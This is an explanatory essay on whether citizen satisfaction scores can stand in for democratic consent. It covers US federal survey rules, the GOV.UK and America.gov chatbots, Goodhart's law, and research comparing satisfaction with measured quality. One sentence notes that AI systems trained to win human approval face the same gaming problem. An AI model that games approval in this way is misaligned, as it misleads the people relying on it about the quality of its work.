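# Citizen satisfaction scores as a stand-in for democratic consent

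## What does it mean to run public services on satisfaction scores?

A satisfaction score summarises how users rate a service, usually in a short survey after they use it. Someone who renews a passport online, for example, might be asked to click on one of five faces, from frowning to smiling. A government runs its services on such scores when officials act on them, for example by rebuilding a website that rates badly, praising an office that rates well, or keeping or dropping a new telephone system based on callers' ratings. Governments borrowed much of the technique from private firms. In the United States, a January 2025 law requires the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to set service standards and performance metrics for the whole government, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

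The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which also rates private companies, surveyed 7,932 randomly selected people about federal services in fiscal year 2026. The services scored 68.6 out of 100, 2.6% lower than the year before, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Service Satisfaction Drops as Call Centers, Websites Lose Ground* (2026). The score is a position on a scale, not the percentage of people who were satisfied. ACSI also scores customer service (74), websites (75), process efficiency (70), information (72) and each of 15 departments and agencies, so officials can see roughly where a fall came from. The State Department's score rose 3% to 77, which ACSI attributed to online passport renewal, which takes ten minutes instead of about forty on paper.

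### Satisfaction, complaints and approval

Agencies collect many satisfaction scores themselves by asking citizens a question at the end of a call or on a web form, and outside bodies such as ACSI collect others by surveying a sample of the public. A survey at the end of a call reaches only people who stayed on the line, so it misses those who gave up in the queue.

Complaint volume is the number of complaints recorded in a period, not the number of problems people had. An agency's complaints office counts the letters, calls and web forms it receives, and ombudsmen (independent officials who look into grievances against public bodies) count the complaints that reach them. To be counted, citizens must know where to complain, have the time and believe that complaining will help. In the 2026 ACSI results, complaint volume stayed flat while the score for how well agencies handled complaints fell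 7%, to 65. An official who tracked only complaint volume would have missed that decline. ACSI interpreted the two figures together as a loss of capacity to resolve complaints, in a year when federal agencies lost many staff. That is a reasonable guess, though a survey cannot prove the cause.

An approval rating is the share of people who tell a pollster that they approve of a government or leader. Polling firms and news organisations collect it from a sample of adults, who may not have dealt with any agency for years. Gallup began asking Americans in the 1930s whether they approved of the way the president was handling the job, and pollsters elsewhere asked much the same about prime ministers. People's answers reflect prices, wars, scandals and party loyalty, and very little of their experience of the queue at the passport office. Satisfaction scores differ much less between Republicans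 and Democrats than approval ratings do. FedScoop's *Survey shows falling satisfaction with government services amid DOGE hangover* (2026) reported ACSI satisfaction scores for 2026 of 72 among Republicans, 70 among Democrats and 65 among independents, all down on the year before. Approval of recent presidents has differed between the two parties by fifty points or more.

Satisfaction also differs from trust in government, since people can evidently think well of the passport office and still distrust the government that runs it. *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust* (Gordon, 2026) cites a poll by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on the federal civil service, in which 27% of Americans trusted the federal government, down from 33% in 2025. Yet in 2025 ACSI's satisfaction score reached 70.4, a 19-year high according to FedScoop's *Government services, tech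 earn high marks from public in pre-shutdown survey* (2025).

### Proxies, and what happens when they become targets

All of these figures are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something that matters but is hard to measure. Here, that is good government, or at least a service that treated someone correctly. A proxy can be useful and still miss a lot. In 2023, New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to answer residents' questions about business, housing and workers' rights. It reportedly told landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, which is illegal there, and Gordon notes that it was offline by September 2026. A landlord who got that answer may well have been pleased, and a survey of the chatbot's users would not have reached the tenant.

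Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described another weakness in his 1975 paper *Problems of Monetary Management*. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. He was writing about the money supply. Officials had found that it moved in a regular way with the rest of the economy, but when they used it to guide policy, the relationship broke down. Goodhart's law now has a broader meaning, that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people are rewarded for moving it. For example, a car manufacturer surveys customers to learn which showrooms treat them well, and ties bonuses to the results. Salesmen soon start asking customers for ten out of ten as they hand over the keys. The scores rise, but the manufacturer learns less from them. This is called gaming, which means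 improving a reported figure in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what the figure stands for.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, made a more pessimistic claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Schools are the usual example. If a teacher's job depends on the results of a reading test, she may drill her class on old test papers and drop history to make room. The ministry then gets a misleading score, as Goodhart would expect, and the children also get a worse education because of the test. Programmers have met a similar problem in AI systems trained to win human approval.

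### What AI changes

For most of their history, satisfaction figures were slow to collect and act on. ACSI's survey of US federal services comes out once a year, and its readers then have to decide what to change, find the money and wait for the next survey. A chatbot makes this cycle much shorter. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the British state's shared websites and apps, has published enough about its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, to show how.

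When a user types a question in ordinary language into GOV.UK Chat, software searches the guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK, for passages close to the question in meaning, and a language model writes an answer from those passages with links to the pages. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that engineers can change the model, its instructions or the weighting of the search, and test each change against a fixed set of questions, partly by using a second language model to grade the answers. Changes that work then reach every user at once.

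Feedback also takes less work to read. In the first public pilot, people asked 23,838 questions, and staff reviewed and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, under 5% of the total. GDS now also runs automated monitoring, which tracks performance continuously and flags possible problems for a person to look at. In principle, such software could read every conversation and check for signs of annoyance as well as errors.

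The service can also differ from one person to the next. Cummings (2026), who directs the GOV.UK app, writes in *GOV.UK app* that more than half the users of the app, which contains the chatbot, have customised it. She planned to test showing people their own driver and vehicle records there and was exploring "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks on the user's behalf. The system that serves citizens can also collect their ratings. Users of GOV.UK Chat send feedback from a menu beside the text box, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. The government keeps conversation logs for 12 months for security and product development, though it says it does not use the data to train the underlying models.

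How quickly a public service can be adjusted does not depend on satisfaction, and the clearest example so far of rapid adjustment comes from politics. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration launched America.gov, a chatbot for the whole federal government. At first it told users that official federal sources did not show widespread fraud changing the result of the 2020 presidential election. Later in the launch, according to Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot*, it began declining to answer some "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached. A department would have needed weeks to change a printed leaflet in every office in the country. Nobody has reported that a satisfaction figure prompted the chatbot's change.

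### How governments judge their chatbots

GDS opened GOV.UK Chat to users of its app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it formally on 14 May, by which time more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The team develops it against six published criteria:

- groundedness, meaning that answers stick to the GOV.UK text that the search found
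- relevance and answer rate
- factual accuracy
- factual completeness
- reliability
- reputational safety, meaning a low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate output

The Government Digital Service measures satisfaction with its chatbot and would like it to rise. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to a follow-up survey of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The account of methods lists 45 survey responses for the app study, and 33 and 29 people out of 45 would give those percentages. Even a random sample of that size would be compatible with a true satisfaction rate anywhere from about half to three quarters.

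The pilots also gave a small example of how designers can raise a satisfaction score without making answers more accurate. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to reply, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies in a test. Speed helps someone in a hurry, but a fast answer about childcare can be as wrong as a slow one. GDS says accuracy matters most to it, so it accepted the slower replies. It has reported accuracy rising from 76%, its earliest benchmark, to 90%. Satisfaction hardly changed over roughly the same period. An early trial with about 1,000 users in central government had found just under 65% satisfied, according to UKAuthority's *GDS reports progress on GenAI chatbot for GOV.UK*. The two surveys covered different people using different versions, and 45 responses are too few to show whether users noticed the improvement.

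Ministers also have call volumes in mind as a measure. Some government call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* lists relief for frontline staff among the chatbot's purposes. In March 2026 an MP asked how a GOV.UK assistant that GDS was piloting with the AI company Anthropic, apparently a separate project, had affected user satisfaction, call-centre volumes and accuracy. Murray (2026), the responsible minister, replied in *Government Departments* that the evaluation would come after the pilot ended.

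Launch coverage of America.gov mentions no comparable published criteria. Its operators claim that it turns "29,000 websites into one" (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*), and it runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models. An executive order requires agencies to connect any online public service that reaches more than 100,000 users in a 12-month span, except tax filing and national-security services (ExecutiveGov, 2026, *Trump Launches America.gov Federal Services Portal*). The White House justified the project by citing the estimated 10 billion hours that Americans spend on federal paperwork each year. Hours saved would be a natural test, but the site cannot yet save many because for now it answers questions and points people to the right office. The White House has promised passport renewal and Medicare enrolment on the site later in 2026,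 but Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, spoke of 2027 for completing transactions there (FedScoop, *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*).

The American site also keeps different data from the British one. According to its privacy notice, the AI providers do not retain users' prompts or the responses, and the site may cache responses for up to two hours. This protects users but gives the operators less to learn from. The order also provides for sign-in through Login.gov, the federal identity service, and it is not clear whether the same rule will apply to users who sign in.

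Singapore's government was testing a chatbot by August 2026. GovTech Singapore and the Public Service Division, the two public bodies behind it, said it would not replace helplines or the officers who speak with the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). It is not clear what measures they will use to judge it.

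### The worry, and the reason to measure anyway

Suppose that a government adjusts its services daily, for each person, to raise its satisfaction scores. Better service raises them, but so, perhaps, do quicker replies, a friendlier tone, lower expectations, or not explaining a rule to the people it hurts. If the government comes to rely on these easier methods, it could become steadily more pleasant to deal with while its citizens lose correctability, which is their ability to find a government's errors, have them reversed and remove those responsible. Officials might then treat the scores as though they were consent, a person's own act of authorising a government. This hypothesis would be supported if scores climbed while wrong decisions stood, and weakened if scores dropped when service got worse and repairs followed. The 2026 chatbots GOV.UK Chat and America.gov provide little evidence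 yet, because they explain rules and do not rule on anyone's case, though the plans go further. Moynihan's *America.gov* quotes Mark Headd, a specialist in government technology, who thinks that building a good interface is easier than keeping such things as agency responsibility and appeal rights intact behind it.

The best reason for measuring satisfaction is that it gives a say to people who otherwise have none. A company finds out from its sales whether customers like what it offers, but Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, points out that government services get no such direct feedback. People who dislike the passport office cannot switch to another. Voters get one choice every few years about everything at once, and visa applicants don't get even that. Complaining takes time and some confidence, while a survey takes a minute and reaches people who would never have written in.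 However, Gordon, who has worked with local governments on public consultation for nearly two decades, finds that officials are seldom inclined to act on the answers.

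## What must United States federal agencies ask the public, and what happens to the answers?

Officials who run the busiest federal services in the United States must survey people about an interaction with the service, whether or not they mean to act on the answers. They must send the answers to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) every quarter, and OMB has committed to publishing them. Congress and successive presidents created these duties in stages between 2018 and 2025. In 2025 OMB cut the instructions explaining them from 17 pages to four.

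### Where the duties come from

The 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act of 2018 is mostly about websites. Agencies must identify the paper and in-person services that would gain most from an online version, and their sites must be accessible, searchable, encrypted and easy to use on a phone. OMB's 2023 guidance on the act tells agencies to let users report satisfaction or dissatisfaction with each web page, often through a "Was this page helpful?" button.

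The survey rules come from a separate source, Circular A-11, the manual that agencies follow when they prepare their budgets. OMB added a part on customer experience, Section 280, in 2018, according to Federal News Network. In December 2021, President Biden issued Executive Order 14058, on rebuilding trust in government through better services. It defined customer experience as the public's "perceptions of and overall satisfaction with interactions with an agency, product, or service", and gave measures of it the same standing as operational measures such as waiting times. It also made OMB's director responsible for naming High Impact Service Providers, federal entities whose public-facing services reach many people or affect them greatly.

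The Government Service Delivery Improvement Act, which became law in January 2025, requires OMB to set service standards and metrics. It passed the House by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent. OMB must name a senior official to lead the work across government, and the head of each agency must name one to lead it there. The act also puts High Impact Service Providers into statute. Unlike an executive order, the act cannot be undone by a president without Congress.

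### From designation to publication

OMB decides which agencies must follow the survey rules. GAO's *Federal Customer Experience* (2025) covered the 37 providers on OMB's list, including the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, and the Farm Service Agency, which lends to farmers. Each provider chooses a priority service in consultation with OMB, so agencies have some say in which of their services people rate. The State Department, for example, chose passport applications. OMB advises providers to pick the one or two most important things they do for the public and to be able to explain the choice.

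OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (Section 280, 2024 edition) gives the fullest account of what should happen after someone applies for a passport online. If the department runs only one survey, it should send it at or near the end of the process, generally within 48 hours. The applicant first gives a statement about trust a thumbs up or a thumbs down, though some agencies use a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The survey then offers a list of reasons, under the question "What about this interaction made the difference?" after a thumbs up or "What could have been better?" after a thumbs down. Finally, the applicant can add comments in their own words. The survey can have at most 15 questions and take at most five minutes, and applicants can skip any question without affecting their application.

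The list of reasons must cover whether respondents got what they needed, how easy it was and how long it took. Where they apply, it must also cover whether respondents understood the process or the decision, whether they felt fairly treated and whether the staff helped. No item covers whether the decision was correct or whether respondents know how to challenge it. They could raise either point in the free-text box, but an agency may ask OMB for permission to withhold those comments for privacy reasons.

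The department sends the raw answers to OMB by the last business day of the month after each quarter ends. OMB can then check the percentages and compare agencies by the reasons people selected. It publishes results on Performance.gov, the federal website for performance information. OMB's *Customer Feedback Data* page displays results only from fiscal year 2023 onwards, when OMB began reviewing the quality of providers' submissions. The page lists the 2021 and 2022 files separately.

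Agencies can also use the answers themselves. In GAO's audit, 29 of the 37 providers reported sharing customer feedback and similar information with their leaders. Providers also send OMB a yearly action plan, now alongside their budget requests. These plans are the most likely way for many complaints about a long form to lead to a shorter one. The Farm Service Agency, for instance, planned an online loan application and cut the application from 29 pages to 13. The agency says this halved the average time to complete it. GAO does not report whether survey answers prompted the change.

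The man with the passport application gets less from the process. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 text requires an agency to reply to someone who gave a thumbs down or to look at his case again. If the department wrongly refused him a passport, he would have to rely on whatever appeal other laws provide. The 2024 text also asked agencies to track how many people abandon an online task and where. Since 31 providers told OMB that they regularly reviewed web analytics, some presumably know how many people give up before they reach the survey.

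### Two questions about trust

The first statement the applicant sees has changed. *Requirements for transforming federal customer experience and service delivery*, a guide on the government's Digital.gov website, gives it as "This [interaction / service] increased my trust in [provider]", which apparently comes from an earlier edition of Section 280. Under that wording, a trust score is the share of respondents who agree that an interaction increased their trust in the agency. The 2024 text of Section 280 instead uses "I trust [Agency X] to deliver on its [mission Y]", followed by the name of the group the agency serves.

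The older statement is about a change in trust and the newer one is about its level, so the same person can answer them differently. A veteran who has trusted the Department of Veterans Affairs for thirty years, and whose phone call went as well as usual, could honestly disagree that the call increased her trust but agree that she trusts the department. Another caller might think the department hopeless and then reach one clerk who sorts out his problem. He could agree that the call increased his trust and still not trust the department.

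An agency that wants to know whether its new telephone script works learns more from the older statement, because the answer depends mainly on the call. Answers to the newer one also reflect everything else people have heard about the agency, including scandals, politics and a relative's bad experience, so they are a better guide to the agency's standing. An agency that switched from one statement to the other could not compare its scores before and after.

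Neither statement can show whether the agency deserves trust. In one of OMB's sample wordings for TSA, passengers say whether they trust the agency, based on their screening, to provide a safe and secure experience. Passengers know how long the queue was and whether the officer was rude, but not how often the scanner misses a knife. If they were in a hurry, they might give excellent ratings to an officer who waved everyone through. Finding out whether TSA deserves their trust requires testing whether someone can get a knife past the scanner.

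When an agency uses the five-point scale, OMB and the agency decide together which ratings count as trust. With 40 fives, 25 fours, 15 threes and 20 lower ratings, the trust score is 40% if only fives count, 65% if fours also count and 80% if threes do too. Two agencies with identical answers could therefore report very different scores. The 2024 text also sets no minimum response rate. If 50 people out of 1,000 reply and 45 of them agree, the trust score is 90%, but the agency doesn't know what the other 950 think.

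In the 2024 text, OMB justified asking these questions by arguing that people's experience of an agency directly affects their trust in government. It cited an analysis by the consultancy McKinsey that put the contribution at 67%. That figure looks far too high given the high satisfaction and low trust of 2025, though good service may still help, and trust might have been lower without it.

### What OMB changed in 2025

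OMB's *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025), the next edition of Section 280, reflected the new act but also left out a great deal.

| | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 pages | 4 pages |
| Priority services for each provider | At least two | At least one |
| Trust statement | Printed, with variations | Not printed; OMB provides the wording separately |
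| Timing of the survey | Generally within 48 hours | No number of hours |
| People who give up online | Agencies should track them | No mention |
| Underserved communities | Repeated instructions to seek their views and remove barriers | No mention |
| Lead official in each agency | Senior accountable official | Lead Agency Service Delivery Official |

OMB kept Biden's definition of customer experience, the quarterly deadlines and the principle that these measures matter as much as financial and operational ones. Providers must still run at least one survey for each priority service. OMB may also have kept the trust statement, which the shorter text omits, since agencies get their templates directly from OMB. But the public can no longer look up the wording in the circular. If a trust score jumped by ten points, an outsider reading Section 280 could not tell whether the service had improved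 or the question had changed.

OMB normally revises the circular every year, but as of October 2026 it does not appear to have issued a 2026 edition of Section 280. The 2025 text schedules capacity assessments for spring 2026, the choice of priority services for that summer and action plans for September.

### Goals without numbers

To find out whether any of this had improved services, GAO's auditors contacted all 37 providers, read the assessments and action plans providers had prepared for OMB from 2022 to 2024, and interviewed OMB staff. Twenty-six providers said they trained employees in customer experience. Improvements to websites, apps and other digital services made up at least two-thirds of the actions planned for each year from 2023 to 2025.

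Twenty-two providers reported that they had built customer experience measures into the performance plans of their senior executives. Agencies rate their top civil servants against these plans, and the ratings help to decide bonuses. The count comes from providers' own answers to a yes-or-no question, and GAO does not describe which measures they used or how much weight the measures carried. One plan might set a target for trust scores, while another might only mention valuing feedback. Still, at more than half of the providers, at least one senior executive apparently has a personal stake in how well the provider scores on customer experience.

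OMB, however, could not tell from the information it gathered how much providers had improved. Its short-term goal was that by the end of fiscal year 2024 every provider would have the "talent required" to collect feedback, test services with users and design around their needs. OMB did not define talent or set a number. In its final report in January 2025, it wrote that nearly three-quarters of providers trained employees and that "dozens of customer experience strategists" had joined the government, but not how many there had been at the start. GAO contrasted this with an older federal goal that can be measured, raising energy productivity by 50% by 2030. It recommended that OMB set customer experience goals with quantitative targets, deadlines and related performance measures. The Department of Veterans Affairs supported the recommendation and suggested that OMB also consider requiring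 customer experience metrics in agencies' annual performance reports. OMB did not comment.

OMB apparently did have one numerical measure of public opinion. The 2024 text mentions a published trust measure for the whole federal government, with a "success target". GAO's criticism concerned the goals for improving the providers, which had nothing similar.

OMB soon had a chance to set better goals. By law, each new administration must publish cross-agency priority goals, which are four-year goals for problems that no single agency can solve, at the same time as its budget. They were due in February 2026. OMB's *President's Management Agenda* (2025) came out on time, in December 2025. It promises "secure, digital-first services that are built for real people, not bureaucracy", fewer confusing websites and the use of AI to cut wasteful processes, but it sets no target for any of them. Forrester's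 *CX Is MIA In This Year's PMA* called its commitment to customer experience the most modest since these agendas began in 2001, and pointed out that the term does not appear in it. Forrester has an interest in the subject because it sells advice on customer experience, but it is right about the wording. The agenda does speak of holding federal employees accountable for "results aligned with Presidential policies".

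GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2026) found in June that OMB had still not said which parts of the agenda were the cross-agency goals, although the budget had come out in April. GAO had asked in December and March, and OMB had not answered. OMB had also not updated Performance.gov, except to archive the previous administration's material and post the agenda. That would mean the feedback agencies were collecting had stopped reaching the public there. ACSI's survey does not depend on OMB, and its overall score fell in 2026 for the first time in five years, according to Heckman's *Federal workforce cuts linked to lower satisfaction scores across government services* (2026).

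### What a sharper target would do

GAO's recommendation makes sense because without a target and a starting point, OMB can't show whether its efforts worked, and Congress can't tell whether to keep paying for them. But Goodhart's law applies to this recommendation too. The 22 providers with measures in their executives' plans can already tie rewards to a number, and a precise national target would give them one to use.

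Suppose that OMB required every provider to reach a trust score of 80% by 2028. An agency that was stuck at 70% could shorten its queues. It could also, without lying to anyone:

- choose a different priority service, such as booking a campsite instead of appealing against a refused benefit
- survey people after an approval and not after a refusal
- ask OMB to count fours as well as fives
- send the survey only to people who finished online

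OMB has some defences. It reviews each survey before it goes out, it gets the raw answers, and providers need its agreement on scoring. When it publishes the data, outsiders can also look for odd changes, though they cannot help much if Performance.gov stays as GAO found it. Cutting priority services from two to one weakens these defences a little, because it makes a flattering choice easier. Leaving the question out of the circular also weakens them a little.

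GAO did not ask for a target on trust itself, and OMB could set targets for other things. OMB's template for action plans suggests some, such as the share of applications that people complete within a given number of minutes. Officials can game those too. Social Security's average telephone waiting time, for example, depends on which callers the agency counts. But an auditor can check a waiting time against the telephone logs, whereas nobody can check whether a caller's trust really rose. That is a good reason for OMB to set its targets on times, errors and completed applications, and to keep the trust statement to catch problems that those figures miss.

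## How closely does satisfaction follow the quality of a service?

A satisfaction survey can reveal problems only if ratings fall when a service gets worse. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested this by comparing ratings with other evidence of quality, such as inspectors' reports, test results or death rates. They have found no correlation for some police forces and a strong one for street cleanliness. In medicine, one large study found that the most satisfied patients were more likely to die than the least satisfied.

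### City services

*Citizen Satisfaction with Urban Services* (1979), by the American public administration scholar Brian Stipak, is the best-known warning that satisfaction may not closely follow quality. Stipak compared residents' opinions of police, refuse collection, parks and other services around Los Angeles with local records of what went into the services and what they did. He found little evidence that the two were related, according to *New York City School Evaluations* (Favero 2012). He suggested that people pay little attention to a service as long as its quality stays within the usual range. For example, a driver notices a pothole that breaks an axle, but not whether the council last resurfaced the road eight or twelve years ago. A mayor who treated satisfaction scores as a measure of performance could therefore praise or blame the wrong departments.

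Studies of emergency services have mostly found no link between satisfaction and measured performance. In 1983, Brown and Coulter compared neighbourhoods in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and found that satisfaction with the police was unrelated to recorded response times, arrests or crimes. Kelly found no link in 2003 for police and fire services across 50 cities. People's ignorance of how well a service performs may not fully explain this, because Percy found in 1986 that their estimates of police response times generally agreed with police records. People may know roughly how long they waited but judge the police on something else, such as whether the officer was polite or solved the crime.

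Many other studies report that people who waited less for the police were happier with them, but these studies took both the wait and the rating from the same survey. Someone who dislikes the police may remember a longer wait and also give a lower rating, so the two answers could be correlated even if the wait had no effect on the rating. Researchers call this common-source bias, and comparing ratings with official records is a way to avoid it.

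Kelly and Swindell (2002), in *A Multiple-Indicator Approach to Municipal Service Evaluation*, compared citizen surveys with administrative measures across cities. Some ratings correlated with the measures and others did not, and satisfaction correlated with benchmarks for results more weakly than they had expected. Comparing whole cities may be part of the problem, since a city's average hides differences within it. Swindell and Kelly (2005), in *Performance Measurement Versus City Service Satisfaction*, divided 17 local governments into 141 areas and found that satisfaction varied within each city, only partly because some areas were richer than others.

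Street cleaning provides the best evidence that survey scores follow the quality of a service. New York City's Scorecard programme, described in the Mayor's Office of Operations' *Evaluating Municipal Services*, sends inspectors to rate the cleanliness of a random sample of street sections. Van Ryzin, Immerwahr and Altman (2008) compared these ratings with a citizen survey across the city's 59 community districts and found a strong correlation. Licari, McLean and Rice (2005) found that residents of 99 small towns in Iowa judged their streets and parks much as trained evaluators did.

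But a strong correlation shows only that residents and inspectors agree on which districts are dirtier. If inspectors rated every district 20 points too high, the correlation would not change. New York may have had this problem. By 2023 Scorecard rated 92% of streets clean, but the Sanitation Department's spokesman told The City (2023) that most New Yorkers did not believe it and that some people found the standards outdated. The state comptroller had already criticised inspectors for judging streets from a moving car, according to FOX 5 NY's *Less than 2% of NYC streets are filthy, Mayor's office report claims*, though the department disputed his audit. When ratings and official records disagree, the records may be wrong, because officials chose what to count and usually chose things that are easy to count.

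### Parents and school grades

New York also has unusually good data on schools, because it has surveyed all parents every year since 2007. *Performance Measures and Parental Satisfaction With New York City Schools* (Charbonneau and Van Ryzin, 2012) compared answers from a survey sent to nearly a million parents with official results for about 900 schools. The official measures predicted how satisfied parents were, even after the researchers allowed for differences between schools and their pupils.

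Favero combined six survey questions into one index of parents' satisfaction, covering 1,164 schools between 2007 and 2009. Background facts, such as the size of the school, its pupils, the year and the share of parents who replied, accounted for 58% of the variation in the index. Adding official measures, including class sizes, attendance, test results, inspections and violent incidents, raised this to 66%. Parents were more satisfied where test results and inspections were better and less satisfied where there was more violence. The official measures may matter more than the extra eight points suggest, since a school's pupils also affect its results, and this method attributes the overlap to the background facts.

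Part of the link was circular, however, because one of the official measures was the city's overall score for each school, and the city based 10% of that score on surveys of parents, teachers and pupils. A school with happy parents would therefore have scored slightly better. Test results and violence did not depend on these surveys and also predicted satisfaction, so the agreement between parents and records is probably real.

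The city's grades may also have influenced parents directly. In 2009, 97% of New York's schools received an A or a B, and the schools chancellor decided the grading was too easy. In *When Accountability Strategies Collide*, Jacobsen, Saultz and Snyder studied 542 elementary schools after the city made it stricter. The next year, 71% of them dropped at least one grade. Average satisfaction fell by 0.15 on a four-point scale, or about 4%, although test scores had risen in three of the six combinations of subject and year group and fallen in the other three. Satisfaction tended to fall where the grade fell, but a higher grade made no detectable difference. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that parents had mistaken a tougher standard for a worse school.

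The timing makes this conclusion doubtful. Parents answered the survey between February and April, and the city published its grades in the autumn. If the 2010 grades followed the usual timetable, parents had not seen them when they answered the 2010 survey. Lower satisfaction also lowers the grade, so the influence could have run the other way. A published grade could still plausibly change parents' minds, but comparing each grade with the next survey would be a better test.

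Parents also seemed not to notice or mind some things that officials record about teachers. In both studies they were more satisfied at schools whose teachers had less experience, and Favero found no link between satisfaction and teachers' formal qualifications. Parents may be bad at judging teachers, or experience and qualifications may be bad measures of teaching. Parents may also want something else from a school. Jerrim, Prieto-Latorre and colleagues found that parents in the Canary Islands cared more about their children's happiness at school than about educational progress. Test results don't measure happiness, so a parent who gave a high rating to a cheerful school with average results would not be making a mistake.

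It is harder to learn from these surveys what a school does well or badly. A single underlying opinion accounted for about 83% of the variation in answers to the six questions that Favero combined, although they covered things as different as comments on homework and the range of courses. Psychologists call this a halo effect, meaning that a general impression affects every specific judgement. Favero could measure particular qualities of a school only after correcting for this effect, and even then only some of them. ACSI's separate scores for websites, speed and information may have the same problem, since people who are annoyed about a delay may mark down everything else too. Parents also tend to answer positively, and a New York University researcher told Molnar (2013) that teachers were better at reporting differences between schools.

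### Satisfied patients

In health care, where mistakes about quality do the most harm, the evidence appears to conflict. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey that asked about 52,000 American adults how often doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and how they rated their care overall. The study then tracked patients' spending over the next year and, for about 36,000 of them, deaths over several years. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more on health care, were more likely to be admitted to hospital, and had a 26% higher risk of death. If 30 in every 1,000 of the least satisfied patients died, about 38 in every 1,000 of the most satisfied would.

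Fenton and colleagues suggested that patients ask for drugs, scans and operations they do not need, and that doctors who want to please them agree. Unnecessary treatment carries risks, so a patient could be grateful for it and still be worse off. Another possible explanation is that sicker people see more of their doctors, like them better and die sooner. The researchers had adjusted for patients' health and chronic illnesses, and the link between satisfaction and death became stronger when they left out the sickest people. But they could only adjust for illness that the survey had recorded.

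Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalysed the same survey, separating deaths that good medical care might have prevented from the others. Satisfaction significantly predicted only the deaths that care could not have prevented. Harm from overtreatment does not easily explain this result, and hidden illness explains it better. Of the five questions, only the one on time spent with the patient was linked to death, and doctors probably spend more time with people who are dying. More than half of the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year, so one year's answer is a poor guide to their satisfaction over several years.

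Reviews of the wider literature are more positive. *A Systematic Review of Evidence on the Links between Patient Experience and Clinical Safety and Effectiveness* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) covered 55 studies and found that better patient experience mostly went with safer and more effective care. A 2014 review by Anhang Price and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Patients are more likely to mention an important symptom when their doctor listens, and to take a medicine correctly when they understand the prescription.

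A common way to reconcile the two is to distinguish satisfaction from experience. Experience questions ask what happened, such as whether anyone explained the side effects of a drug, while satisfaction questions ask how patients felt about it. This helps only a little, because four of Fenton's five questions were about experience. It matters more whether researchers compare patients or hospitals. Suppose that two hospitals each treat 100 people with serious illnesses and 100 with minor ones, and that hospital A is the better of the two:

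| | Average rating out of 10 | Deaths per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, serious illness | 9 | 8 |
| Hospital A, minor illness | 7 | 1 |
| Hospital B, serious illness | 8 | 10 |
| Hospital B, minor illness | 6 | 2 |

Across all the patients, those who gave ratings of 8 or 9 died six times as often as those who gave 6 or 7, but hospital A had both the higher average rating and fewer deaths. A health minister deciding which hospital to inspect needs the comparison between hospitals. A doctor wondering whether to prescribe an antibiotic because the patient wants one should remember Fenton's explanation, which may be true of some treatments even if it does not account for the deaths in that survey.

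### What people can see

The studies probably differ in large part because residents see the condition of their own street every day but rarely see how well a fire brigade trains. The same applies within a single service, where patients can tell whether a doctor explained a blood test but usually not whether it was the right test. In *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care*, Chang and colleagues (2006) compared the ratings of 236 older patients with their medical records. Patients gave higher ratings to doctors who communicated well, but their ratings were unrelated to whether they had received the recommended tests and treatments.

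People's answers also depend on their expectations, as Van Ryzin found in *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services* (2004), and on their opinions of government. In ACSI's 2026 survey, the gap between Republicans and independents was nearly four times as large as that year's fall in the overall score. Some of that gap may reflect differences in the services people use, but agencies should be careful about comparing offices in places with different politics. Brown and Benedict's 2002 review of over 100 studies of attitudes to the police found that Black people viewed the police less favourably than white people did. That difference shouldn't be treated as mere prejudice, since the police may well have treated Black people worse.

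Satisfaction ratings can also depend on what else the survey asks. In *Citizen Satisfaction*, Larsen (2016) reports an experiment in which questions about future budgets affected how people judged a service's present performance. If an agency added a question about spending cuts to its survey, its ratings might change even though the service had not.

Some services also deal with people whose interests differ from everyone else's. A restaurant owner may be pleased with a health inspector who ignores mice, and a taxpayer with an auditor who misses an offshore account. As with the landlords who used MyCity, a survey would miss the people harmed. Police officers who stop a drunk driver serve mainly the people he might have hit. Larsen points out that citizens pay for services they never use and receive some they never asked for, which rarely happens to a shop's customers. A high rating from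 someone who was taxed, policed or inspected could therefore reflect bad work as easily as good work.

### Who answers

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Its size depends on two things, the share of people who do not answer and how different their views are:

error = share who do not answer × (score among those who answer − score among those who do not)

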